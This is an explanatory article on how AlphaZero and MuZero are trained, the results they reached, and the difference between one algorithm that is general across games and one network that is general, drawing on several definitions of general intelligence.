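# One algorithm for many games or one agent for many tasks: AlphaZero, MuZero and the meaning of "general"

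## How AlphaZero and MuZero learn, and what was trained for each game

AlphaZero (2017) and MuZero (2019) are game-playing programs from DeepMind, Alphabet's artificial intelligence laboratory in London. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces change sides and can return to the board. MuZero learned the same three games and 57 video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Neither program learned from games played by people. Both learned to play far better than people at nearly everything they trained on, and DeepMind changed the training method very little from one game to the next.

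The researchers described their work on AlphaZero and MuZero as general. That word can describe a training method that works on many games, or a single trained player that is good at many games. For these two programs the difference is large because of how they learn and what a round of training produces.

### Networks, policies and search

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers (here, an encoding of a board position or a screen image) and computes other numbers from them. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs become useful. Everything the network has learned is stored in its weights, so copying them to another machine copies the skill. A training run is one complete process of turning an untrained network, usually one with random weights, into a trained one.

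AlphaZero's network produces two outputs for each position, a policy and a value. The policy gives each possible move a probability, as a first guess at which moves are worth considering. The value is a number from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win) that estimates how the game will end for the player about to move.

The weights come from reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards rather than from worked examples. The program acts, receives a score from the game, and is trained to make the actions that led to good scores more likely. In chess, the only reward comes at the end of the game. The program learns chess through self-play, which means playing against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as fast as it does.

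Tree search means looking ahead through possible sequences of moves before choosing one. The current position is the root of the tree, each legal move is a branch, and each reply is a further branch. The full tree for chess or Go is far too large for any computer to explore. AlphaZero and MuZero both use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds only part of the tree, mostly along sequences that look promising.

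### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Each DeepMind program from AlphaGo to MuZero relied on less built-in human knowledge than the one before it. AlphaGo defeated the European Go champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later version defeated Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo had separate policy and value networks, and the policy network first learned by imitating the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which had a single network with both outputs and learned from self-play alone. It beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Zero still exploited two properties of Go: a position means the same thing after rotation or reflection, and its games ended only in a win or a loss. Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with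 a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which does not rely on either property, because pawns move only forward and chess games often end in draws. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which looks ahead without the rules that AlphaZero had used for this. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis names AlphaProof, a system that proves formal mathematical statements, as the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture.

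### One training cycle of AlphaZero

Training begins with random weights, so play in the first games is close to random. The program then repeats a cycle of searching, playing and fitting.

Before each move in a self-play game, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations, each of which follows a path down the search tree from the current position. At every step, the simulation chooses the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability that the network's policy gave the move and N is the number of times earlier simulations tried it. A move with a high P is therefore tried early, but its bonus shrinks with each visit, and after a while simulations keep choosing it only if it leads to positions with high values.

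When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The policy output supplies the P for each new branch, and the program uses the value output to update the average Q of every branch on the path back to the root. After all 800 simulations, the program counts how often it tried each move at the root and converts the counts into search probabilities, written π. If 560 of the 800 simulations began with the same move, that move's search probability is 0.7.

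The method depends on π being better than p, the network's first guess. Silver and colleagues measured this improvement for AlphaGo Zero in Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time. The network alone, always playing the move it rated most probable, reached 3,055, and with search it reached 5,185. Search therefore lets the network generate examples of play much stronger than its own and then train on them.

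The program chooses a move according to π, with some added randomness so that it tries unusual moves, then searches again from the new position for the other side. It repeats this until the game ends with an outcome z of −1, 0 or +1. The search probabilities π and the final outcome z then serve as the network's training targets for each position in the game.

Fitting means changing the weights so that the network's outputs p and v come closer to these targets. A formula called the loss measures how far off they are:

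l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The symbol θ stands for all the weights together. A procedure called gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower l, then makes those changes.

The term (z − v)² is the squared error in the predicted outcome. For a position the network valued at 0.2, it is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 if the player went on to win and (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44 if the player lost.

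The term −πᵀ log p, called the cross-entropy, measures how badly the network's policy p matches the search probabilities π. It is the sum, over all legal moves, of the search probability times the logarithm of the network's probability, with the sign reversed. For example, if the search gives three legal moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the network gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the term is about 1.15. If the policy matched the search exactly, the term would fall to about 0.80, its lowest possible value for this π. Lowering the term trains the network to immediately propose the moves that previously took 800 simulations to find.

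The last term, c‖θ‖², is the sum of all the squared weights, multiplied by a constant c. It discourages large weights, which helps prevent the network from overfitting, that is, fitting accidental details of its training data.

The loss contains nothing specific to chess, shogi or Go. The game enters through the positions, the legal moves and the outcome z. That outcome and any finished games the search reaches tie training to actual game results, because π otherwise rests on the network's own estimates.

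The new weights are used immediately in self-play, where they make the search stronger, and the stronger search produces better training targets. AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only after it won 55% of its games against the current best one. AlphaZero has no such test and continually updates a single network. Training took 700,000 steps of gradient descent, each on a batch of 4,096 positions, while 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (tensor processing units, or TPUs) generated the games. Silver and colleagues report that training for chess used 44 million games and took about nine hours.

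### How MuZero does without the rules

AlphaZero learns strategy from scratch, but its programmers supply the rules in the form of a perfect simulator of the game. The search uses the simulator to determine which moves are legal, which position follows each move and whether the game has ended. Such a simulator is easy to write for a board game, but many practical problems have none. MuZero keeps the tree search and replaces the simulator with three functions, all parts of a neural network that the program trains as it plays.

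The representation function, h, turns what the program has observed so far into a hidden state, which is simply a block of numbers:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

The observations o are recent board positions, or the last 32 frames of an Atari game along with the actions that led to them. The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action a, and computes the reward r that the action would bring and the hidden state that would follow:

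rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

The prediction function, f, computes a policy and a value from a hidden state, much as AlphaZero's network does from a board:

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

To consider a knight move in chess, MuZero applies h to the recent positions, then g to the resulting hidden state and the knight move, then f to the new hidden state. To consider a reply, it applies g again. After the root, the search uses hidden states instead of board positions. Schrittwieser and colleagues train these states only to support correct predictions of policy, value and reward, so the network can represent the situation in any way that serves that purpose, and the states need not resemble a board.

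This arrangement replaces the simulator in all three of its roles. The dynamics function predicts the consequences of a move. AlphaZero excludes illegal moves everywhere in the search tree, but MuZero does so only at the root, where the actual game provides the list of legal moves. Deeper in the tree, MuZero relies on its policy, which soon gives illegal moves almost no probability because they never occur in the games it trains on. MuZero also does not treat the end of the game specially. AlphaZero's search stops at checkmate and uses the true result, while MuZero's search can continue past the end, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same value.

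MuZero trains all three functions together. The program takes a stretch of a game it has already played, applies h at the start, and then applies g five times in a row using the actions it actually took. At each step it compares the predicted policy with the search probabilities from that moment, the predicted reward with the actual reward, and the predicted value with a target value. In board games the target is the final result. Atari games can last 30 minutes and give points along the way, so their target is the reward over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of everything after that. The loss is the sum of these errors plus the same penalty on large weights that AlphaZero uses.

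MuZero has no perfect copy of the game in which to try out a move before playing it. DeepMind describes this as mastering games without rules, but every move MuZero plays is still subject to the real game's rules, and it is given the legal moves at each turn and the score.

### The results

DeepMind published two sets of results for AlphaZero. The 2017 preprint reported 100-game matches with one minute of thinking time per move. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018) reported a larger evaluation in which each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. The 2018 figures are the ones to use. AlphaZero played the champion programs Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi, and AlphaGo Zero in Go.

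| Game | Opponent | 2018 result (used here) | 2017 preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
| Shogi | Elmo | 91.2% of games won | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 61% of games won | 60 wins, 40 losses |

Most of AlphaZero's chess games against Stockfish were draws, but it won about 26 games for each one it lost. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against a version with a strong library of opening moves. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

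In Go, AlphaZero won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had also trained for 700,000 steps. DeepMind had trained another version of AlphaGo Zero for 3.1 million steps. The result therefore shows that the more generic method did at least as well as the Go-specific one after the same number of training steps, but not that AlphaZero was stronger than the best AlphaGo Zero.

MuZero equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, with no simulator in its search. On the 57 Atari games its median score was 2,041.1% of human performance. This percentage sets random play at 0 and a human tester at 100:

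(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

River Raid is the middle game in the ranking. Random play scores about 1,339 points, the human tester scored 17,118 and MuZero scored 323,417. The previous best program, R2D2, had a median score of 1,920.6%.

A median does not show how low the lowest scores are. MuZero scored below the human tester in six games, according to the game-by-game scores in the supplement to *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020), the version of the MuZero paper published in *Nature*. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must take a long series of correct actions before earning any points.

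### A separate training run for every game

AlphaZero played chess, shogi and Go with three separately trained networks. "We trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game," Silver and colleagues write in the preprint, and they repeat this in nearly the same words in the *Science* paper. Each instance began with random weights and trained on one game, so the one that beat Stockfish at chess had never received a Go position. The three networks had the same basic design and, with a few exceptions, the same settings. The name "AlphaZero" refers both to the training algorithm and to each of the three players it produced.

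The training details indicate that MuZero was trained in a separate run for each game. Schrittwieser and colleagues report using 16 TPUs for training and 1,000 for self-play "for each board game", and 8 for training and 32 for self-play "for each game in Atari". A variant of MuZero that needed less data used 200 million frames per game. *MuZero* (2020), an article on DeepMind's website by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, gives the same figure per training run.

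To check how reliable the method was, the researchers trained MuZero ten separate times on each of five Atari games. The ten Q\*bert runs had an average final score of about 237,000 and a standard deviation of about 193,000, so the same algorithm could produce players of very different strength on the same game. MuZero's Q\*bert score in the main results table is 72,276.

MuZero's published results thus come from at least 60 trained networks, three for the board games and 57 for Atari. The Atari median of 2,041.1% is taken across 57 networks, each tested only on the game it had trained on.

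## Two meanings of "general": one algorithm for many tasks, one agent for many tasks

MuZero's published scores are good evidence about the algorithm that trained its networks, but they are not evidence that any one network could play two of the games.

A training algorithm has algorithmic generality if, with little change, it produces a competent agent for each of many tasks, in a separate training run for each. An agent has single-agent generality if it is competent at many tasks with one set of weights. Anyone who claims either kind of generality has to specify a threshold for competence, such as the score of a good human player, and a list or class of tasks.

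### The order of the quantifiers

"Every room in this hotel has some key that opens it" is true of almost any hotel, but "Some key opens every room in this hotel" is true only if there is a master key. The two sentences differ in the order of "every" and "some", which logicians call quantifiers and write as ∀ and ∃.

The two kinds of generality differ in the same way. Let G be a class of games, θ a set of weights, and C(θ, g) the statement that an agent with weights θ is competent at game g.

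Algorithmic generality: ∀g ∈ G ∃θ such that training on g yields θ, and C(θ, g)

Single-agent generality: ∃θ such that ∀g ∈ G, C(θ, g)

Algorithmic generality allows different weights for each game, whereas single-agent generality requires one set of weights, fixed before the game is chosen, to work for every game in the class.

Algorithmic generality does not imply single-agent generality, as a toy case shows. Suppose two games, Red and Blue, show the player the same picture of a red button and a blue button. The red button wins in Red and the blue button wins in Blue. An algorithm that trains a fresh agent on each game soon produces two perfect agents. But a single agent that sees only the picture can't tell which game it is playing. If it presses red with probability p, it wins on average a share p of its rounds of Red and 1 − p of its rounds of Blue, so in at least one game it wins no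 more than half its rounds.

The obstacle disappears if the picture includes the name of the game, or if the agent can play several rounds and remember which button won. There are then weights that let the agent win both games, but training may not find them. For games as large as chess and Go, whether it does depends on the size of the network and on whether learning one game interferes with the other.

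Single-agent generality does not guarantee an algorithm that can learn each game separately, either. If one set of weights is competent at every game in G, then competent weights trivially exist for each game, but the procedure that trained them may have needed all the games at once, or a large store of human play, and might produce nothing useful from a single game.

The definition of algorithmic generality is imprecise in two ways. First, a single lucky training run would satisfy "training on g yields θ". Luck can matter, since MuZero's ten runs on Q\*bert ended with very different scores, so a fair reading requires most runs to succeed. Second, "with little change" is vague. A programmer could write 57 different training methods, add a line of code that picks the right one for each game, and call the package one algorithm. AlphaZero differs from such a package because its researchers changed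 so little between games.

*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a game theory paper, defines superhuman performance for a single AI across a class of games. It calls the AI superhuman over the class if it outperforms a human player in at least one of the games, the human outperforms it in none, and experts never judge its strategy to be below average.

### Three specialists and an all-rounder

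The scores in this table are invented. A score of 0 means random play, 80 counts as competent, and 100 matches a strong human player. Every agent can make legal moves in every game.

| Agent (invented) | Draughts | Hex | Backgammon | Best score | Worst score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts specialist | 150 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 50 |
| Hex specialist | 5 | 140 | 5 | 140 | 5 | 50 |
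| Backgammon specialist | 0 | 20 | 130 | 130 | 0 | 50 |
| All-rounder, trained on all three games | 90 | 95 | 85 | 95 | 85 | 90 |

By best score the all-rounder comes last. By worst score it comes first, and it is the only agent competent at all three games.

Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, gives general formulas for the last three columns:

best case: Φmax(π, M) = max over μ ∈ M of E[R(π, μ)]

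worst case: Φmin(π, M) = min over μ ∈ M of E[R(π, μ)]

average case: Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over μ ∈ M

Here π stands for a whole system, not for AlphaZero's search probabilities. M is the set of tasks, μ is one task, R is the system's result on it, E is the expected value, used because results vary between attempts, and p is each task's weight in the average. In all three formulas, π stays the same while μ changes. MuZero's Atari median is not this kind of score because MuZero uses a different network for each game.

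DeepMind's results tables resemble a fifth row that takes the best number in each column: 150, 140 and 130. The lowest number in that row is 130, well above the all-rounder's 85. For any collection of agents and games,

max over θ of (min over g of R(θ, g)) ≤ min over g of (max over θ of R(θ, g))

On the left, we choose one agent and then look at its worst game. On the right, the game is fixed first and we choose the best agent for it. In the example, the left side is 85 and the right side is 130, so using one agent for everything loses 45 points. Without the all-rounder, the left side drops to 5 while the right side stays at 130. Specialists can therefore become arbitrarily strong at their own games without raising the left side.

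The average is a poor measure of breadth. A draughts specialist that scored 300 in its own game and 0 in the others would average 100 and beat the all-rounder. Hernández-Orallo also points out that an average makes sense only if the scores are on comparable scales, since a task with scores up to 10,000 outweighs a task with scores up to 1. He considers the worst-case score more robust against systems that do well on many easy problems and badly on the hard ones.

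Judging generality by the worst score can also be too harsh. A single task on which an algorithm makes no progress brings that score to zero, as Montezuma's Revenge did for MuZero. If "every game" means all 57 Atari games and "competent" means at least as good as the human tester, then even MuZero's algorithm does not count as general, because it fell short in six games, though it met the standard in the other 51. A claim of generality is easier to check when it includes the number of exceptions allowed.

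### Where one agent ends

Calling something "one agent" requires knowing where the agent begins and ends. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that researchers have used the word "agent" in different ways since it entered computer science in the 1970s. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that better vocabulary would not settle the matter, because an observer must draw a boundary around something before judging whether it is an agent, and usually several boundaries are reasonable. They borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holding a stick may or may not count it as part of themselves, depending on what they are doing with it. For a program that learns with a neural network, the boundary could enclose every layer or only the last few, and the choice can change quantities such as the best possible policy.

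*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency then depends on perspective and is no longer an objective feature of a system. That is a serious objection if the aim is to identify which things are agents. It matters less for counting skills, because once someone has drawn a boundary, whether the system inside it can play Hex is a matter of fact.

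The three specialists from the table could be put in one file, with a few lines of code that recognise the game and pass the position to the right network. From outside, this bundle looks like one agent with one large set of weights. It scores 150, 140 and 130, so its worst score is 45 points higher than the all-rounder's worst score. By the bare definition, the bundle has single-agent generality, and to a higher standard than the network that learned all three games.

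Many people will feel that combining separate programs and calling the result one general system is a cheat. Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* that one AI system could write a bedtime story and another could beat anyone at Go, but no single system could do both. A company could have made that claim false by putting both programs behind one chat window, but hardly anyone would have called it an advance in AI.

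The bundle has three limitations. Its switch has no network for a fourth game. Nothing it learned about Hex helps it play draughts, so deleting the Hex network would leave its draughts play unchanged. And each new game requires another full training run and another network. These limitations matter to a researcher who wants to know how much training the next game will need, though not to a customer who wants to play only those three games. The same question arises in real products when general-purpose models hand chess positions to a chess engine.

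A learner that forgets poses a different puzzle. One program might train on draughts until it is competent, then learn Hex with the same weights and lose its skill at draughts, then learn backgammon and lose its skill at Hex. If θₜ is the program's weights at time t, then for every game there is a time t at which θₜ is competent. But there is no time at which θₜ is competent at every game, so a test on any given day would find a specialist. The first of these two claims has the same quantifier order as algorithmic generality, with moments in place of separate training runs.

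The time and computing power needed for relearning still matter. If the program needs ten minutes to relearn draughts, its owner may hardly notice the loss, but nine hours on thousands of chips would be hard to ignore. Testing the weights at one moment cannot reveal this difference.

General game playing is a research field that deals with a third case. Its programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language shortly before play begins, and must then play without a human programmer modifying them. A simple program of this kind doesn't need to learn anything in advance. It can use the rules to simulate many possible continuations and choose the move that turned out best. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) mentions two competitions with a similar aim, the Animal-AI Olympics and the video-game competition GVGAI. Both test agents on tasks or games that the agents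 have not seen before.

A general game player is one agent with very wide single-agent generality if the rules count as an input, like the position on the board, but a new agent for each game if the rules count as part of the agent. Treating the rules as an input is more natural, because the organisers give the same rules to every competitor and nobody rewrites the program. AlphaZero also has the rules, but it needs a new training run before it can play a new game. An agent can play many games and still play them badly, so a general game player also has to meet the threshold for competence.

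In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate the difference between people and specialised machines by imagining that the rules of chess change. Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, they write, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless without a lot of human help. Later experiments tested trained networks on such changes.

If the organisers of a general game playing contest gave competitors nine hours and thousands of chips between announcing the rules and the first move, a program could use the time to run AlphaZero's whole training process. This suggests a wider boundary for the agent, one that includes the learning algorithm, the machines that generate self-play games and their current network. This larger agent starts out unable to play chess and becomes very strong by practising against itself. Much the same happens with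 shogi and Go.

With this boundary, there is one agent, and it succeeds at every game. Algorithmic generality becomes single-agent generality because the algorithm now counts as the agent, although the machines are unchanged. We routinely draw the same boundary for people, so a woman who learned chess at six and Go at thirty counts as one agent.

The comparison with her fails when AlphaZero changes games. Before it could go from chess to shogi, its researchers had to supply a new simulator and start again from random weights. She could still play chess after she took up Go, and nobody had to rebuild her. AlphaZero's training system is therefore an extreme case of a forgetting learner, and it needs people to move it from one task to the next. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, ask a related question about modern systems, which gain tools,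 memory and new training over time: "When does one agent become a different agent?" They call the question complicated and recommend regularly reassessing systems in use.

A workable convention is to define the agent as whatever a tester can freeze and then try on every listed task without further training. By this definition, the bundle counts as one agent for many tasks, as does a general game player that plays well enough. The forgetting learner does not, and neither does AlphaZero, because each of its frozen networks plays only one game.

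Some researchers would want a stricter definition. Chollet argues that adding tasks to a test does not change what it measures if the developers know the tasks in advance. They can train the system for each task or build in knowledge about it, so the results measure skill at those tasks and reveal little about the ability to handle new ones. He distinguishes "system-centric" generalisation, to situations the system has not met, from "developer-aware" generalisation, to situations neither the system nor its developers have met. MuZero was tested on 57 Atari games, a standard set that its developers knew well.

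This is a good argument for testing on unseen tasks, but a weaker one for making them part of the definition. An agent that does a thousand known jobs well is general in a sense that matters to employers and regulators, even if it fails at a new one. Requiring shared knowledge would have a different drawback, because whether an agent counted as general would depend on the inside of its network, which outsiders often cannot examine. Measuring these things separately is more informative. Zero-shot transfer, which means using a trained network on a new task with no further training, measures performance on unseen tasks. Fine-tuning means training that network further on the new task, and the amount an agent needs shows how easily it adapts. Comparing joint with separate training, using the same data and the same total network size, shows whether the tasks share anything useful.

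### Scoring an agent and scoring a learner

Well-known definitions of general intelligence draw the boundary in different places, so they measure different things. Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg went on to co-found DeepMind. Their formal version, called universal intelligence, is a sum over environments:

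Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over μ ∈ E

π is the agent, and μ is an environment, meaning anything that takes in actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as a game. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

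There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves the weight for every extra bit of description, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts about a million times as much as one with a 30-bit description. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on it too. Test-takers are expected to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

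The sum fits the single-agent meaning of "general", because the same agent π faces every environment. Success in some environments can make up for failure in others, unlike in a worst-case score. The agent learns during its lifetime, so a slow learner misses reward it could have earned in the meantime. The sum therefore automatically accounts for time spent adapting, and any environment may be a task the agent has not seen before.

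Deep Blue gets a very low score. It can only play chess, which has a tiny weight because it takes a long program to describe. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that records which rewards followed which actions and usually repeats the most rewarding action. By the same reasoning, AlphaZero's chess network would score badly however well it plays. The formula allows the bundle's switch, since it places no limits on an agent's internal workings, but the bundle would hardly do better because a few complex games add almost nothing to the total.

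Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a motivation for the measure. This matters because weights that favoured complicated environments could put Deep Blue above the crude learner.

Chollet distinguishes an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces, and one of his examples closely fits AlphaZero. An algorithm that creates and trains neural networks for games is an intelligent system, and a network trained on one game is a skill program. He attributes the skill to the network and any intelligence to the algorithm.

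He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. With slightly simplified symbols, his formula is:

I = average over tasks T of [ω · s · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)], summed over training courses C

For each task, s is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value that the evaluator places on solving it. C is one possible course of training that reaches this level, and p(C) is its probability. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of a good solution, from 0 to 1, that is still missing when the learner's starting knowledge is combined with the simplest program that handles its training situations perfectly. P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the learner had at the start. E, for experience, is the relevant new information that it received during training.

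Suppose two learners reach the same skill on a task with GD = 0.5, and both start with P = 0.1. If the first needs experience of 0.4, its ratio is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. If the second needs 0.9, its ratio is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. Chollet's main complaint about contests in board games and video games is that developers can produce skill with unlimited data or built-in knowledge, so we can infer little about the learner from a high score alone.

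This measure concerns algorithmic generality, since each task can have its own skill program. For simplicity, Chollet assumes that the learner starts every new task from a blank state, though he notes that the definitions could extend to lifelong learning. The basic formula therefore neither penalises forgetting old skills nor rewards keeping them.

AlphaZero is still hard to score, because the result again depends on whether its built-in simulator counts as part of the learner or part of the task. The formula counts information but not computing time, which Chollet treats as a separate kind of efficiency. So if the simulator is part of the learner, a short program could in principle find a strong player by testing candidates against the simulator until one succeeded. Nearly the whole solution would then count as prior knowledge, and the score would be close to zero. If the simulator is part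 of the task, what AlphaZero learns from self-play counts as experience instead.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is one sign of intelligence but questions whether everything people mean by the word reduces to it. Chollet does not present his definition as the only valid one. It is useful for judging AlphaZero mainly because it distinguishes the learner from what it produces.

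### Two columns or six grades

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg (2023), rates finished systems in a table with performance in the rows and generality in the columns. AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most things at least as well as people. Performance runs from Level 0, no AI, to Level 5, "Superhuman", or better than every human. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level. It has two categories, "Narrow" for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "General" for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

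AlphaZero appears in the Narrow column at Level 5, "Superhuman Narrow AI", beside the chess program Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaGo is one level lower, with Deep Blue. (Cuéllar and colleagues cite the framework but describe AlphaGo as superhuman, which is one level too high.) AlphaZero would be in the same cell if a single network had mastered all three of its board games, rather than a separate network for each, because three board games are still a clearly scoped set of tasks.

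One of the framework's principles is to judge "capabilities, not processes". A bundle of enough specialists could therefore count as broad. It would still not qualify for the General column unless it could also learn new skills, so an agent's rating depends partly on how well it learns.

Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list and how many a system has to master. They expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, because people are generally intelligent and still fail at some tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up, finds that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes a framework based on cognitive abilities.

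*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) also calls AlphaZero narrow, but for a different reason. It treats AlphaZero as one program that plays three games, and considers it narrow because it cannot transfer its skill to another field. Under the paper's definition, an AGI solves distinct problems without retraining for each, so expertise at chess should help it play shogi.

*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view and calls a system general if outside users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks. By this definition, a bundle of separately trained networks is as general as one jointly trained network that offers the same tasks. The paper also warns that a system can look general-purpose or specialised depending on how broadly someone describes its purpose. For example, MuZero's results can be described as covering 60 games,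 four domains if Atari counts as one, or the single domain of games.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the framework of Morris and colleagues a valuable starting point but object to a simple choice between narrow and general. Generality comes in degrees, they argue, and a reasonable forecast of an agent's impact needs to take the degree into account. Their own scale has six grades:

| Grade | What the agent can do |
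|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain |
| G.1 | One specific task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to closely related domains |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks, such as board games |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that call on different cognitive abilities |
| G.4 | Most domains of human cognitive work |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks |

They place AlphaGo at G.1 and Waymo's self-driving car at G.2. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two language models, are both at G.3.

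The finer scale shows a difference that the two columns miss. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not grade AlphaZero, but their descriptions suggest two possible grades. Each trained network plays one game and belongs at G.1 with AlphaGo. If "AlphaZero" is read as the name of one agent that plays chess, shogi and Go, it belongs at G.2. The networks taken together fit neither grade well, because they master a set of related games, as G.2 requires, but transfer nothing from one game to another, which is the defining feature of G.1. Breadth and transfer usually rise together in people, so a scale that combines them works well enough there. Systems like AlphaZero need a separate entry for each, along with a note of whether the grade applies to the algorithm or to a network it trained.

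## What stays fixed and what changes when the algorithm moves to a new game

An algorithm that needs new code and new settings for every game is hardly one algorithm. The AlphaZero and MuZero papers list what the researchers changed between games, so readers can judge how small the changes were.

### AlphaZero's settings for chess, shogi and Go

AlphaZero used the same tree search, loss formula, network body, number of simulations per move and learning rate for all three games. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights. DeepMind had tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings with an automatic optimiser, but for AlphaZero it reused one group of settings for every game without tuning them again. This table shows what the researchers changed between games.

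| Set for each game | Go | Chess | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 19 × 19 | 8 × 8 | 9 × 9 |
| Input planes | 17 | 119 | 362 |
| Moves in the policy output | 362 | 4,672 | 11,259 |
| Exploration noise, α | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Very long training games | scored as they stand | count as draws | count as draws |

Each game also needed its own simulator of the rules.

An input plane is a grid the size of the board that holds one fact about each square. One chess plane, for example, has a 1 wherever the player to move has a knight and a 0 everywhere else. In each game, the network receives the last eight positions. A Go position takes two planes, one for each side's stones, and one extra plane gives the colour of the player to move, so the total is 2 × 8 + 1 = 17. A chess position takes 14 planes, 12 for the pieces and two for repeated positions. Seven extra planes cover colour, move number,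 castling rights and moves without progress, so the total is 14 × 8 + 7 = 119. Shogi has more types of piece, and its planes must also record which captured pieces each side holds, so the total is 45 × 8 + 2 = 362.

The policy output for chess describes a move by the square a piece leaves and the way it travels. Each of the 64 squares has 73 options: 56 queen-like moves (eight directions, up to seven squares), eight knight moves, and nine ways to promote a pawn to something other than a queen. That gives 4,672 moves, most of them illegal in any given position. Go needs only one output for each point on the board and one for passing.

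AlphaZero adds exploration noise by mixing random numbers into the network's move probabilities at the root. The number α controls how widely the noise spreads. The researchers made α smaller for games with more legal moves. A chess position typically has a few dozen, and a Go position often has hundreds.

Someone who knew the rules of shogi but had never seen a good game could have written nearly all of this. Nothing in the planes indicates that a rook is worth more than a pawn. The exceptions are the noise and the limit on game length. These depend on how many moves a typical position offers and how long a typical game lasts, both of which a programmer can find by counting.

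The choice of encoding also mattered little. When Silver and colleagues replaced the structured move output for chess and shogi with a plain list of moves, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost identical.

### MuZero's two configurations

Moving from board games to Atari required more changes. Schrittwieser and colleagues used one configuration for the three board games and another for the 57 Atari games.

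| Setting | Board games | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations per move | 800 | 50 |
| Value target | final result | rewards over ten steps, plus the search's estimate of the rest |
| Discount on later rewards | none | 0.997 per step |
| Loss for values | squared error | cross-entropy |
| Loss for rewards | left out | cross-entropy |
| Choice of training examples | uniformly random | favours positions with large errors |
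| Positions per training step | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Input | last 8 boards (100 in chess) | last 32 colour frames and actions |
| First layers | keep the size of the board | shrink a 96 × 96 image to 6 × 6 |

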